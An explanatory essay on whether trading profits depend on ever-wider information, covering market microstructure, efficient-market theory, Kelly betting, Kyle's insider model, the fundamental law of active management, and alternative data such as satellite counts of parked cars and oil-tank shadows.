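# Does an Edge in Financial Trading Come From Ever-Wider Information?

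## Why a trading profit needs information that prices lack

Financial trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and contracts whose value depends on them. Most people who profit from it do so without special skill, by holding a wide range of shares for years and collecting the return that the market pays for bearing the risk of a fall. An *edge* is an expected profit, after costs, beyond what anyone would earn by taking the same risk. To have one, a trader must act on something that the price does not yet reflect.

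Traders look in very different places for information that prices lack. Some study satellite images, ship movements and news. Others pay almost no attention to the world outside the exchange and react to the orders arriving on it, often within microseconds. So it is not obvious that an edge comes from ever-wider information. The question also matters outside finance, because some writing on artificial intelligence suggests that a system must be able to reason about the world at large to excel at real-world tasks.

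### How an exchange arrives at a price

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. A trader can add an offer to the list with a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against the best standing offer.

Suppose the highest standing offer to buy a share is $9.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.01, for 300 shares. The two-cent gap is the *spread*, which here equals 20 *basis points*, or hundredths of one per cent. Someone who wants 200 shares immediately pays $10.01, and the quotes don't change. Someone who wants 1,000 shares buys those 300 and must get the rest from the next offers, at $10.02 and $10.03. The price rises because the order uses up the lowest offers, even though nobody has decided that the share is worth more. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama,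 1970) explained consecutive price rises on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange this way. Traders call the movement that their own orders cause *market impact*, and it gives them a worse price.

Many of the waiting offers come from *market makers*, traders who quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker who buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01 makes two cents a share and needs no opinion about the company. The danger is *adverse selection*, the loss a market maker takes when the other side of a trade knows more. If the seller has just learned that the company lost its largest customer, and the price then drops to $9.50, the market maker loses 49 cents a share, about as much as it earns from 25 round trips.

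It matters a good deal who is on the other side of a trade. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book on AI, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loved Super Mario. The sellers have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of the game, the first fund to find out would have bought shares, pushing up the price until the discovery offered no further profit.

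*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) describes how economists usually explain why anyone would sell to a buyer who knows more. They divide traders into two groups. Informed traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Uninformed traders have none and trade because they need to turn assets into cash, or cash into assets. For example, a pension fund with pensions to pay sells whether or not the price is good. The theory needs uninformed traders because well-informed profit-seekers would have no one to profit from if they traded only with each other.

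### The efficient-market hypothesis

Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He admitted that this is too vague to test, and supplied a sharper version. Write $\Phi_t$ for a body of information at time $t$, and $r_{t+1}$ for the return on an asset over the next period. The surprise in the return is

$$z_{t+1} = r_{t+1} - E(r_{t+1} \mid \Phi_t),$$

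where the second term is the return that investors require for the asset's risk, given $\Phi_t$. If the market is efficient with respect to $\Phi_t$, the surprise averages zero for anyone who trades on $\Phi_t$ alone. Prices can still jump. What a trader cannot do is use $\Phi_t$ to predict the average size and direction of the surprise.

The three forms of the hypothesis differ in what goes into $\Phi_t$:

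- In the weak form it contains only past prices and returns, so no chart pattern or trend rule can earn an edge.
- The semi-strong form adds everything public, such as company accounts and announcements. Reading annual reports with care then earns no edge either.
- Under the strong form it includes private information, and even a director who deals on company secrets does no better than anyone else.

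The early evidence for the weak form was good, though not perfect. Tests found real patterns in past prices, but not ones that gave traders an edge. Daily returns on the thirty shares of the Dow Jones index showed slight persistence from one day to the next, but Fama pointed out that a correlation of 0.06, statistically significant in those samples, explains only about 0.36% of the variation in the next day's price. Researchers also tested "filter" rules, under which a trader buys a share after its price rises by a set percentage and sells after it falls by the same percentage from its peak. With filters of around 1%, the rules beat simply holding the shares before costs, but a floor trader's clearing fees, about 0.1% for a purchase and sale together, were enough to remove the advantage.

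On public information, Fama cited Ball and Brown's study of 261 large firms from 1946 to 1966. By the month firms announced their annual earnings, share prices had already adjusted to 85 to 90% of the information in the announcements.

Testing whether professionals have information that prices lack is harder, because a fund can earn a high return merely by taking more risk. The usual remedy is to split the return into *exposure*, the part earned by holding the market or a common style of stock, and *alpha*, the part due to selection. If a riskless deposit pays 3%, the market returns 8%, and a fund's holdings swing 1.2 times as much as the market, the fund should make 3 + 1.2 × (8 − 3) = 9% with no skill. If it makes 10%, its alpha is one percentage point.

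The economist Michael Jensen used this kind of norm to judge 115 American mutual funds over 1955–64, and Fama reports the results. After all charges, 89 of the funds fell short of the norm, and on average their investors ended the ten years about 15% poorer than if they had held a mix of the market and a riskless asset with the same risk. When Jensen added back every expense, including an estimate of brokerage commissions, the average shortfall became a surplus of 0.09%. Funds that did well in one part of the period were no more likely than others to do well in another. The fund managers were well paid and had wide business contacts, but as a group they knew nothing useful that prices lacked. This finding depends on the norm, however, because any such test also tests the assumed reward for risk. If that assumption is wrong, a fund can appear to have alpha when its returns come only from exposure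 to risk.

### Why prices must leave something over

It is hard to see why anyone would pay for research that cannot earn an edge, or how prices could reflect any information if nobody did research. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this puzzle in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that pays $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can learn $\theta$ by spending $c$ on research, but no research reveals $\varepsilon$. Traders who do not pay see only the price, though they know from long experience how prices relate to pay-offs. The supply of the risky asset varies at random, and these traders cannot observe it.

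1. Traders who have paid, and who find that $\theta$ is high, buy the asset and drive its price up.
2. The others see the higher price and infer that $\theta$ is probably high. They cannot be sure, because a small supply would have raised the price too.
3. As more traders pay for research, the price follows $\theta$ more closely, and those who did not pay get more of the information free. The gains from trading with them also have to stretch across more researchers.
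4. Traders go on switching until paying $c$ and not paying it leave them equally well off.

At that point the model gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac},$$

where $a$ measures the traders' dislike of risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who reads only the price with that of someone who did the research. If $ac$ is 0.05, the price-reader faces about 10% more variance. As research gets cheaper the ratio falls towards one and the price gives nearly everything away. Oddly, more random variation in supply leaves the ratio unchanged: it hides the researchers' information better, which makes research more rewarding, which draws in just enough extra researchers to cancel the effect.

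Without the random supply, the price would reveal $\theta$ to everyone, so each researcher could stop paying for information and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and somebody could profit by paying for information again, as long as $c$ is not too high. There is therefore no equilibrium in which competitive prices contain all costly information, which leaves what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

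They could prove this only for one convenient case, with normally distributed pay-offs and a particular attitude to risk. The verbal argument seems to require much weaker assumptions, and later work on how trades move prices uses it in general terms. In *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand*, Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo (2008) describe markets as efficient to first order and necessarily inefficient to second order.

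In the model, the gap between price and value only covers the cost of research. Traders start out identical, and those who pay for information end up no better off than those who don't. An edge in the strict sense, a profit after costs, therefore takes more than collecting information. The trader has to get it more cheaply or sooner than the competitor who only just breaks even, or learn more from it.

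### Efficient for one trader and not for another

Efficiency depends on the information set $\Phi_t$ as well as on the market, and traders differ in what they know. Under Malkiel's 1992 definition, quoted in Franzoni's (2025) lecture slides, a market is efficient with respect to some piece of information if revealing it to every participant would leave prices unchanged.

Ability matters as well as knowledge. Hasanhodzic and colleagues propose calling a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy using those resources can make a profit. In the simplest case of their proof that memory matters, a price moves up or down by one unit each day. Coin tosses decide the first two moves. On the third day the price rises if those moves matched and falls if they differed, and then the cycle repeats with new tosses. A trader who remembers only yesterday's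 move can do no better than chance on any day, but one who remembers the last two moves can predict the third move of every cycle. Fama had described almost the same sequence in a footnote to warn that the usual correlation tests would miss the pattern because they compare moves in pairs.

If a price instead follows a fresh coin toss every day, no amount of memory helps anyone predict it. A trader with a one-day memory can't distinguish this price from the earlier one, which a longer memory would make predictable. A long record of human failure, such as that of Jensen's fund managers, is therefore much better evidence that no human can predict a price than that the price is unpredictable.

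*Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) ties the weak form of market efficiency to the computer science question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. If it can't, past prices may contain real patterns that no feasible search will find.

Yudkowsky and Soares generalise the idea as "relative efficiency". One agent's estimates are efficient relative to another's if the second cannot predict which way the first will err. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI, illustrates this mainly with share prices in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, saying that anyone who thinks they can reliably foresee 10% monthly moves in large American companies is mistaken. This claim is about people and does not imply that today's prices are efficient relative to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human.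 A weaker version of this gap already exists between human traders and automated systems, which can exploit brief mispricings that humans cannot, as Weinberger (2024) notes in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*.

These advantages are temporary, lasting only while a trader stays ahead of other investors. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that a stable forecasting pattern disappears once many investors discover it, because their trades move the price.

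### Wide information, narrow information and the claim under test

By 1970 Fama could find only two groups that researchers had shown to have private access to information. Company insiders knew things about their firms that the public did not. "Specialists" on the New York Stock Exchange were market makers who each kept the order book for particular shares, and the law barred them from showing the full book to anyone else. According to figures Fama quotes, specialists sold above their last purchase price on 83% of their sales. Some of that must be the ordinary spread, so the figure does not isolate the value of seeing the book. Still, specialists made their money from a list of orders and needed no special knowledge of the companies.

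*Wide-information trading* is trading on facts about the world outside the exchange, such as sales, shipments, harvests or news. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who did well by working out before others how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. *Narrow microstructure trading* is trading on the orders, quotes and prices of an exchange, usually over seconds or less. Exchange specialists did this early on using their book of orders, and high-frequency trading firms do it today.

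Trading can help to test the claim that excelling at any real-world task requires modelling the whole world. The claim comes from a weaker idea. Arbital's article *Almost all real-world domains are rich* holds that most things in reality are entangled with many other things, so that even a game of chess offers options far beyond the board, such as bribing the opponent or sabotaging the cameras. A companion article, *Real-world domain*, contrasts a robotic driver that only steers and brakes with one that runs a hedge fund and hires a human to drive. Both articles concern the range of options open to a capable agent, and neither takes the further step of claiming that an agent must model everything in order to excel. Arbital even gives an example of an entanglement too faint for any agent to use, the pull on the Moon of a pebble thrown on Earth.

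The stronger claim should be most likely to hold in trading, because almost any fact can affect some price. A frost in Brazil can affect the price of coffee, an election can affect currencies, and a delayed ship can affect the price of its cargo. Competition has already removed most of the profit from facts that everybody knows, so it seems natural to look for others. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (Barucca and Morone, 2025) reports a result by the economists Jarrow and Larsson that an efficient market stays efficient if traders have less information, but not necessarily if they have more. Adding information can therefore create an opportunity for profit where there was none. This appears to support the claim, but the result does not require the added information to be about the outside world. The contents of an order book would also count.

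Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that almost any event in the world might affect the decision a person in business ought to make, yet that person "need not know of these events as such". If a source of tin disappears, such as a mine, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it without learning why. Manufacturers only have to respond to the price, but a trader who wants an edge has to act before the price has finished moving, and for that somebody may need to know about the mine. That somebody need not be the trader, who can see in the order book that buyers are starting to use up the offers to sell, and can profit from the rise without hearing that a mine has closed.

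## What one more source of information is worth

One trader sees buyers using up the offers in the tin market, another hears that a mine has closed, and both predict the same rise in price. Someone with both kinds of information should do better than either of them, but it isn't obvious how much better, because the news and the order book overlap. Information theory and economics offer several ways to measure the difference.

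### How fast a well-informed gambler's money grows

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open. The teams are equally good, so the odds are even and a winning bet returns twice the stake. If the results always arrive without error, the gambler bets all the money each time and doubles it.

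Now suppose the wire is right only 55% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, because a very unlikely run of wins would bring an enormous fortune. But a single loss ruins the gambler, and sooner or later one comes. Kelly therefore asked how fast capital grows over a long series of bets if the gambler always stakes the same fraction $f$ of it. When the wire is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p$, the growth rate is

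$$G = q\log_2(1+f) + p\log_2(1-f),$$

measured in doublings per bet. The best fraction is $f = q - p$, which gives

$$G_{\max} = 1 + p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q.$$

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already derived the right-hand side as the number of bits that a noisy channel carries per symbol. It is the *mutual information* between signal and outcome, the amount by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. For a wire that is right 55% of the time, it is about 0.0072 bits. The gambler stakes a tenth of the capital each time, gains about 0.5% per bet and doubles the money roughly every 138 bets.

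A wire that is right 60% of the time yields about 0.029 bits, four times as much as one that is right 55% of the time, because growth rises with roughly the square of the advantage over a coin toss. Making one source more accurate can therefore be worth more than finding another like it.

The result also holds when the odds are not even. Kelly calls odds fair if they match the probabilities of the outcomes without the wire. Odds that are too generous attract bets, which lower the odds, and he thought the same feedback probably operates in stock market speculation. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can also profit from the unfairness, and the wire still adds exactly its mutual information to his growth rate.

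### What a second source adds

Write $H(X)$ for the uncertainty about an outcome $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty that remains after seeing a signal $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the difference between them. With two signals, uncertainty falls first from $H(X)$ to $H(X \mid Y_1)$ and then to $H(X \mid Y_1, Y_2)$. Adding the two falls gives the chain rule:

$$I(X; Y_1, Y_2) = I(X; Y_1) + I(X; Y_2 \mid Y_1).$$

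The last term is what the second source is worth to someone who already has the first.

Suppose the gambler acquires a second 55% wire whose errors are independent of the first's. The two wires agree about 50.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right 59.9% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out and the gambler doesn't bet. The average gain is about 0.0144 bits per game, almost exactly double the 0.0072 from one wire. If the second wire only repeats the first, it adds no information and the gain stays at 0.0072.

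A source can even be accurate on its own and still add nothing. A newspaper might print the first wire's results but reverse one in ten. It would be right 54% of the time, which is worth about 0.0046 bits to a reader with no other information, but nothing to the gambler who already has the wire.

A source can also be worth more combined with another than it is alone. In the repeating three-day price pattern described earlier, neither of the first two moves helps predict the third by itself, but together they determine it, so the second is worth a full bit to someone who already has the first. This is the best theoretical argument for gathering information widely, because a trader who tests sources one at a time may discard sources that are useful only in combination. Still, no collection of sources can remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, which for an even-odds bet is one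 bit.

### From the racetrack to the stock market

Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, replaced the bets with shares. Their investor divides wealth among any number of shares and reinvests everything after each period. The extra information $Y$ can be world events, the behavior of a related market or past outcomes, so the theorem covers wide and narrow information alike. If $\Delta$ is the increase in the best growth rate that $Y$ makes possible, then

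$$0 \le \Delta \le I(X;Y).$$

Each bit of information at most doubles the investor's wealth. Kelly's gambler gets the full doubling, but an investor in shares may gain much less, and gains nothing from information that can't change a decision. In one of Barron and Cover's examples, one share always keeps its value and another loses either a quarter or a half, with equal probability. A signal that reveals which loss is coming carries one bit, but it is worth nothing to an investor who can only buy shares, because they would avoid the second share either way.

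The lower limit is zero because an investor can always ignore a signal, but this assumes that the investor knows how reliable the signal is. If a wire is right 55% of the time, a gambler who believes it is right 60% of the time stakes 20% of the capital instead of 10% and loses almost all the growth. One who believes it is right 65% of the time stakes 30% and typically loses half the capital about every 43 bets, which is worse than having no wire.

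Trading costs can also make a source of information worthless unless it is combined with another. Kelly worked out the best bets when a racetrack keeps part of the stakes. Suppose a winning dollar now returns $1.80 instead of $2. A single 55% wire gives an expected return of 99 cents on the dollar, so the gambler shouldn't bet. With two independent wires, the expected return is about $1.08 on the dollar when they agree. If the gambler bets only on those games, capital grows by about 0.0028 bits per game, averaged over the whole series.

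### Why even a perfect forecaster has a limit

Kelly's formula assumes that a gambler reinvests the winnings and can stake any amount without changing the odds. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week, and cannot reinvest, should maximize expected winnings instead. A trader who has grown as large as the market allows is in much the same position. That trader needs to know how many dollars a piece of information can earn, which depends on how prices respond to orders.

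Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, provides the standard model. In its simplest version there is one asset and one round of trading:

1. The asset's true value $v$ has a normal distribution with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. One trader, the insider, knows $v$ and chooses an order of $x$ shares.
2. Uninformed traders place a combined order $u$, which is random, averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The insider cannot see it in advance.
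3. Market makers see only the total, $x + u$. They set the price at their best estimate of $v$ given that total, and on average they make no profit.

In equilibrium the insider's order and the price are

$$x = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v - p_0), \qquad p = p_0 + \lambda(x+u), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},$$

and the insider's expected profit is $\sigma_v \sigma_u / 2$.

Suppose the uncertainty about value is $2 a share and the typical size of the uninformed order is 10,000 shares. The price then rises by one cent for every 100 shares that traders buy on balance. If the asset is worth $2 more than expected, the insider buys 10,000 shares. This pushes the price up by $1 on average and leaves a profit of $1 a share, or $10,000 in total. The average profit over all possible values of the asset is also $10,000. Buying 20,000 shares would push the price up by the full $2 and leave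 no profit.

The insider gains what the uninformed traders lose, because the market makers only break even. The uninformed traders' orders also hide the insider's, which Kyle calls camouflage, much as the random supply hides information in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Without this camouflage, the price would move to the true value before the insider could profit from knowing it perfectly.

Doubling the amount of uninformed trading doubles both the insider's order and the insider's profit. The price reveals no more than before, because half of the original variance remains in either case. More rounds of trading also increase the insider's profit, up to a limit. If trading is continuous, the insider trades gradually and makes exactly twice as much as in a single round, $20,000 in the example, and the price reaches the true value by the end.

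The model also shows how much weak information is worth. Suppose the informed trader has only a signal that explains 1% of the variance in value, and nobody knows the rest. The standard deviation of the resulting forecast is one tenth of $2, or 20 cents, so the expected profit is $1,000. With one hundredth of the information, the trader earns one tenth of the profit, because market makers face less adverse selection and move the price only a tenth as much in response to each order. The trader can trade as many shares as the perfect forecaster, at a profit of about ten cents a share instead of a dollar.

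Each further source adds less profit. A second one that explains another 1% of the variance adds $414, raising the profit to $1,414. The hundredth, which completes the trader's knowledge, adds about $50. These figures assume that market makers know how well informed the trader is. If they set prices as though they faced a perfect forecaster, the first source would earn only $100.

### Many weak forecasts instead of one good one

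Kyle's limit applies to one asset over one trading period, so an obvious way round it is to trade many assets many times. The usual guide to what this achieves is a rule that Richard Grinold published in 1989, known as the fundamental law of active management. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

$$\text{information ratio} = \text{skill} \times \sqrt{\text{number of independent bets}}.$$

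The information ratio is a portfolio's return above a benchmark divided by the risk taken to earn it. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The square root appears because expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the fluctuations partly cancel and so grow more slowly.

A trader with a skill of 0.05 who makes 100 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.5. One with a skill of only 0.005 who makes a million such bets has a ratio of 5. If each bet simply wins or loses, the first trader is right 52.5% of the time and the second 50.25%. The chance to get a higher ratio with less skill is a large part of the appeal of trading very often on very little information.

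The information ratio doesn't account for the amount of money traded. If the traders could place their bets one after another at fair odds, staking Kelly's fraction each time, the first would typically gain about 13% in a year, and the second would multiply the starting capital about 270,000 times. No market could absorb bets that large, so a business with a superb information ratio may earn only modest profits in dollars.

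Making bets independent is also much harder than making many of them. Bank shares respond to the same interest rates, and a thousand forecasts from one model share its mistakes. Suppose the profits on any two bets have a correlation of 0.01. A million equal bets then spread risk no better than 100 independent ones, and the second trader's information ratio falls from 5 to 0.05. The first trader, with the same correlation between bets, still has a ratio of about 0.35. Menchero notes that many practitioners wrongly count each stock in a portfolio as an independent bet, and so expect too much.

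A source can also work well in some months and badly in others. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, allow skill to vary randomly over time. In the version of their formula that Menchero gives,

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\overline{\text{IC}}\,\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1 - \overline{\text{IC}}^2 + N\sigma_{\text{IC}}^2}},$$

where IR is the information ratio, $\overline{\text{IC}}$ is average skill, $\sigma_{\text{IC}}$ is its standard deviation and $N$ is the number of assets. However large $N$ becomes, the ratio cannot exceed $\overline{\text{IC}}/\sigma_{\text{IC}}$. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends the same quotient as a more consistent estimate of the information ratio than Grinold's.

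If skill averages 0.005 and also has a standard deviation of 0.005, a million bets placed at once give a ratio of about 0.98, instead of the 5 that constant skill would give. Spreading them over 250 days, at 4,000 a day, raises the ratio to about 4.8, as long as each day's skill is independent of the last, so that bad days don't tend to come in long runs. Repeating bets over time averages out the variation in skill, which adding more assets on the same day can't do.

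Trading costs and estimation errors reduce the benefit further. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) finds that allowing for the cost of turnover always lowers the information ratio. *Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2020) uses simulations to argue that adding securities, forecasting factors or trades based on Grinold's rule is often self-defeating. The trader has to estimate how much weight to give each new source, and a mistake can cost more than the source earns, as it did for the gambler who trusted the wire too much.

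### Learning a little about everything or a lot about one thing

Traders also have limited time and staff, and must decide what to study. In *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification*, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2009) show that spreading research across many assets can be a mistake, even though the standard advice is to spread money that way. In their model, an investor with a fixed capacity for learning first decides how much of it to devote to each asset, then sees the resulting signals and chooses what to buy.

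Investors' decisions about which assets to study and which to hold reinforce each other. A forecast is worth more when it applies to a thousand shares than to one, so investors gain more from studying assets they expect to hold in quantity. Studying an asset also reduces their uncertainty about it, which is a reason to hold more of it. Studying a single asset can therefore bring increasing returns.

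Whether an investor does better by specializing depends on how research adds to knowledge and on the investor's attitude to risk. In this example, two assets are alike, and the precision of the investor's knowledge (one divided by the variance) starts at 1 for each. Research can either multiply precision, by four in total, or add two units to it. The simplified figures below show the benefit in three of the cases.

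| Effect of research | Benefit depends on | All on one asset | Half on each | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies precision | Sum of precisions | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Specialize |
| Adds precision | Product of precisions | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Spread |
| Multiplies precision | Product of precisions | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Either |

The sum describes an investor who minds a risky portfolio more than the risk that the research will prove useless, while the product describes one who dislikes both risks equally. If research multiplies precision, specializing is also best for investors who become more willing to take a gamble of a given size as they grow richer, which is another common attitude to risk.

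Investors who specialize choose to study the asset with the highest expected reward relative to its uncertainty, which tends to be one they already understand well. As their capacity for learning grows, they concentrate even more. Investors who spread their research instead study the assets they know least about.

Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp think the multiplying version is closer to real financial research, in which each finding narrows the search for the next. The adding version also has an odd defect, because merely splitting each share into two changes how much the investor can learn about the company. As evidence for specializing, they cite a finding that investors with concentrated portfolios beat diversified ones by as much as 3% a year. Another study found that funds concentrated in a few industries returned 1.1% a year more than less concentrated funds. Both findings fit the theory,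 but they don't show that specialized learning caused the higher returns. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp also point out that American managers mostly research American assets, though language and access could explain that just as well.

Specializing can remain worthwhile when investors compete. If everyone studied and bought the same asset, its price would rise, so with enough capacity to learn, investors in the model choose different assets to study. Specializing may still have diminishing returns, for example if part of an asset's risk can't be learned about.

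The result applies more to the number of assets an investor studies than to the range of facts they study about each one. A coffee specialist might follow the weather, shipping and Brazilian politics, while a trader who reads only order books might read them for thousands of shares.

### When information has a price

Free information cannot make a lone investor worse off if that investor judges its reliability correctly, but information that reaches everybody can make people worse off. For example, if everyone learned in advance which houses would burn down this year, the owners of those houses could no longer buy insurance. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) finds that, in markets where people cannot insure against every risk, better information can leave them better or worse off overall.

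Useful information usually costs money, so a trader has to compare its price with what it adds. In the example based on Kyle's model, a source that explains 1% of the variance is worth well over $500 to a trader with no other information, but less than $500 to one who already has a similar but independent source. In both the model and Barron and Cover's theorem, facts about the outside world have no advantage over facts about orders.

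The price of information depends on how many others want it. Veldkamp (2005), in *Information Markets and the Comovement of Asset Prices*, observes that information has a high fixed cost to produce, so competing sellers charge less for information in high demand. This encourages investors to buy what others are buying, even though they would profit more from knowing something others don't.

Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2014), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, extend Kyle's one-period model to almost any pattern of correlation among signals. The simplest case of overlap is one in which $n$ traders all know the asset's exact value. Solving Kyle's equations for that case gives each of them an expected profit of

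$$\frac{\sigma_v\sigma_u}{(n+1)\sqrt{n}}.$$

With the same figures as before, two such traders make about $4,700 each, and ten make about $575 each. A trader who could explain only 1% of the variance would make $1,000 if no other trader had any information.

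## Satellite images, ship tracking and payment records

Traders pay for information that explains only one or two per cent of the variation in price movements. For example, a subscription to counts of the cars parked outside American stores cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* that growth in these counts had a correlation of 0.12 with the movement in retailers' share prices when the companies announced their results, so it explained about 1.5% of the variation. Car counts, ship positions and card payments are forms of *alternative data*, which means data on companies or economies from sources other than company accounts and official statistics.

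### From a parked car to a trade

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over parking lots to see how his stores were doing. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling daily counts from satellite images, which a trader can use as follows:

1. A satellite photographs a store. Software counts the cars inside a fixed boundary, and people check the count. At one Target store in California, on a September morning in 2016, cars filled 146 of 540 spaces.
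2. The trader adds up cars and spaces across all the stores with images. For Target that quarter, the total was 156,977 cars in 595,340 spaces, a fill rate of 26.4%.
3. The trader compares this with the same stores in the same quarter a year earlier, which removes ordinary seasonal swings. Target's fill rate had been 26.9%, so it fell by about 2.1%. Averaging over a whole quarter also dilutes the effect of a rainy day, though not of an unusually snowy winter.
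4. Past quarters show how to turn the change into a sales estimate. In Katona and colleagues' sample, fill-rate growth that was 4.9 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 0.8 points more sales growth at existing stores. Target's decline would therefore lower a forecast of its sales growth by about a third of a point.
5. The trader compares the estimate with the consensus, the average forecast of the analysts who follow the company. If analysts already expect a weak quarter, the share price probably reflects it and there is nothing to trade on.
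6. If the estimate is well below the consensus, the trader sells the shares short before the company reports. This means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less. If the estimate is well above the consensus, the trader buys.

Estimating a retailer's profits from satellite images of its parking lots loses information at each step. RS Metrics had images of only 58% of the average retailer's stores. Satellites can't photograph the inside of underground or multistory parking lots, and clouds and trees hide others. They also pass over between late morning and early afternoon, so they miss people who shop in the evening. Even a perfect count would not show how much each driver spends, what customers order online, or whether the store filled its parking lot by cutting prices. A trader can therefore predict sales correctly and still lose money because profits are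 lower than expected.

The counts were still useful. Katona and colleagues had 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 stores belonging to 44 retailers from 2011 to 2017. They tested a strategy that bought the quarter of retailers with the highest fill-rate growth and sold short the quarter with the lowest, over the three days around each company's results. The shares it bought beat comparable shares by 1.7%, and those it sold short lagged by 3.1%. After fees for borrowing shares, the combined gain was 4.7%. The short sales probably did better because a fall in the fill rate predicted sales nearly three times as strongly as a rise did.

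This is a large return for three days, but it comes from few stocks. The sample contains about 23 retailers in an average quarter, which leaves about six to buy and six to sell. A fund with $10 million on each side would have made roughly $1.9 million a year before trading costs, enough to pay for the data and some staff. With $1 million on each side it would have made about $190,000, which might not cover the subscription. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model every trader faces the same research cost, but in practice a fixed fee favors large funds.

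Some of the trades on the other side came from small investors. In the five trading days before bad results, short sellers increased their positions while individuals were buying. However, the method used to identify individuals' trades is unreliable and missed 65% of them in a later experiment. Market makers seem to have noticed the risk of adverse selection. After RS Metrics began covering a retailer, the spread on its shares in the weeks before results widened by 19% of its average level, relative to spreads at similar companies. Kyle's model predicts this widening when some traders become better informed.

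Before anyone could buy such counts, some investors had a rough idea of them because they were near the stores. Kang, Stice-Lawrence and Wong (2021), in *The Firm Next Door*, compared car counts at 92,668 stores of 71 retailers with the shareholdings of institutions such as funds. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, institutions raised their holdings by 9 to 14% when counts at nearby stores were one standard deviation higher. They did not respond the same way to the company's overall performance. The trades that reflected local counts earned about 2% a year more than their risk would justify. But Kang and colleagues also found that some institutions kept relying on local stores that were poor guides to the company.

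When satellite counts of cars in store parking lots went on sale, institutions with access began to respond to activity at all of a retailer's stores, without giving extra weight to nearby ones. Wider information was clearly better here, because a thousand parking lots represent a national chain better than five do. But the additional images all helped to estimate the same thing, the chain's sales.

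### Oil tanks and tankers

Oil traders once counted tankers through binoculars and sent helicopters with infrared cameras over storage tanks, as Fortune (2017) recounts. They can now buy estimates based on shadows. Many crude oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil to limit evaporation. As the tank empties, the roof sinks and the wall casts a longer shadow on it. The wall also casts a shadow on the ground outside, and the length of that shadow depends on the wall's full height. A low sun lengthens both in the same proportion, so the time of day doesn't matter:

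$$\text{fraction full} = 1 - \frac{\text{length of inner shadow}}{\text{length of outer shadow}}.$$

If the inner shadow is 5 meters long and the outer one 20 meters, the tank is three-quarters full. Multiplying that fraction by the tank's capacity gives the number of barrels.

Satellite estimates of oil stocks fail under cloud, and Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon (2019), in *Eye in the sky*, used this to test whether the estimates matter to the market. The US Energy Information Administration surveys oil companies about their stocks as of Friday morning and normally publishes the total the following Wednesday. If traders have already learned from satellites how much oil there is, the official figure should move the price less after a clear week than after a cloudy one.

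Mukherjee and colleagues measured cloud cover over ten places with about a third of US oil storage capacity. One was Cushing, Oklahoma, a pipeline hub that held 14% of US crude stocks at the end of 2016. They called a week cloudy if even its clearest day was unusually overcast. From 2014 to 2018, an unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in crude stocks lowered the oil price by 51 to 55 basis points after cloudy weeks. After clear weeks, the effect was 5 to 10 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero. Between 2007 and 2011, when few traders had satellite estimates, cloud cover made no difference to the effect.

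This is better evidence of cause and effect than the retail study. RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover and may have chosen ones that were changing for other reasons, whereas the weather is outside anyone's control. The evidence does not show what subscribers earned, but the reaction after cloudy weeks gives an idea of what early knowledge is worth. If surprises follow a bell curve, a trader who knew the official figure in advance would gain about 0.4% on an average announcement. That is much less than the 4.7% on retailers' shares, but the opportunity comes every week and in a far larger market.

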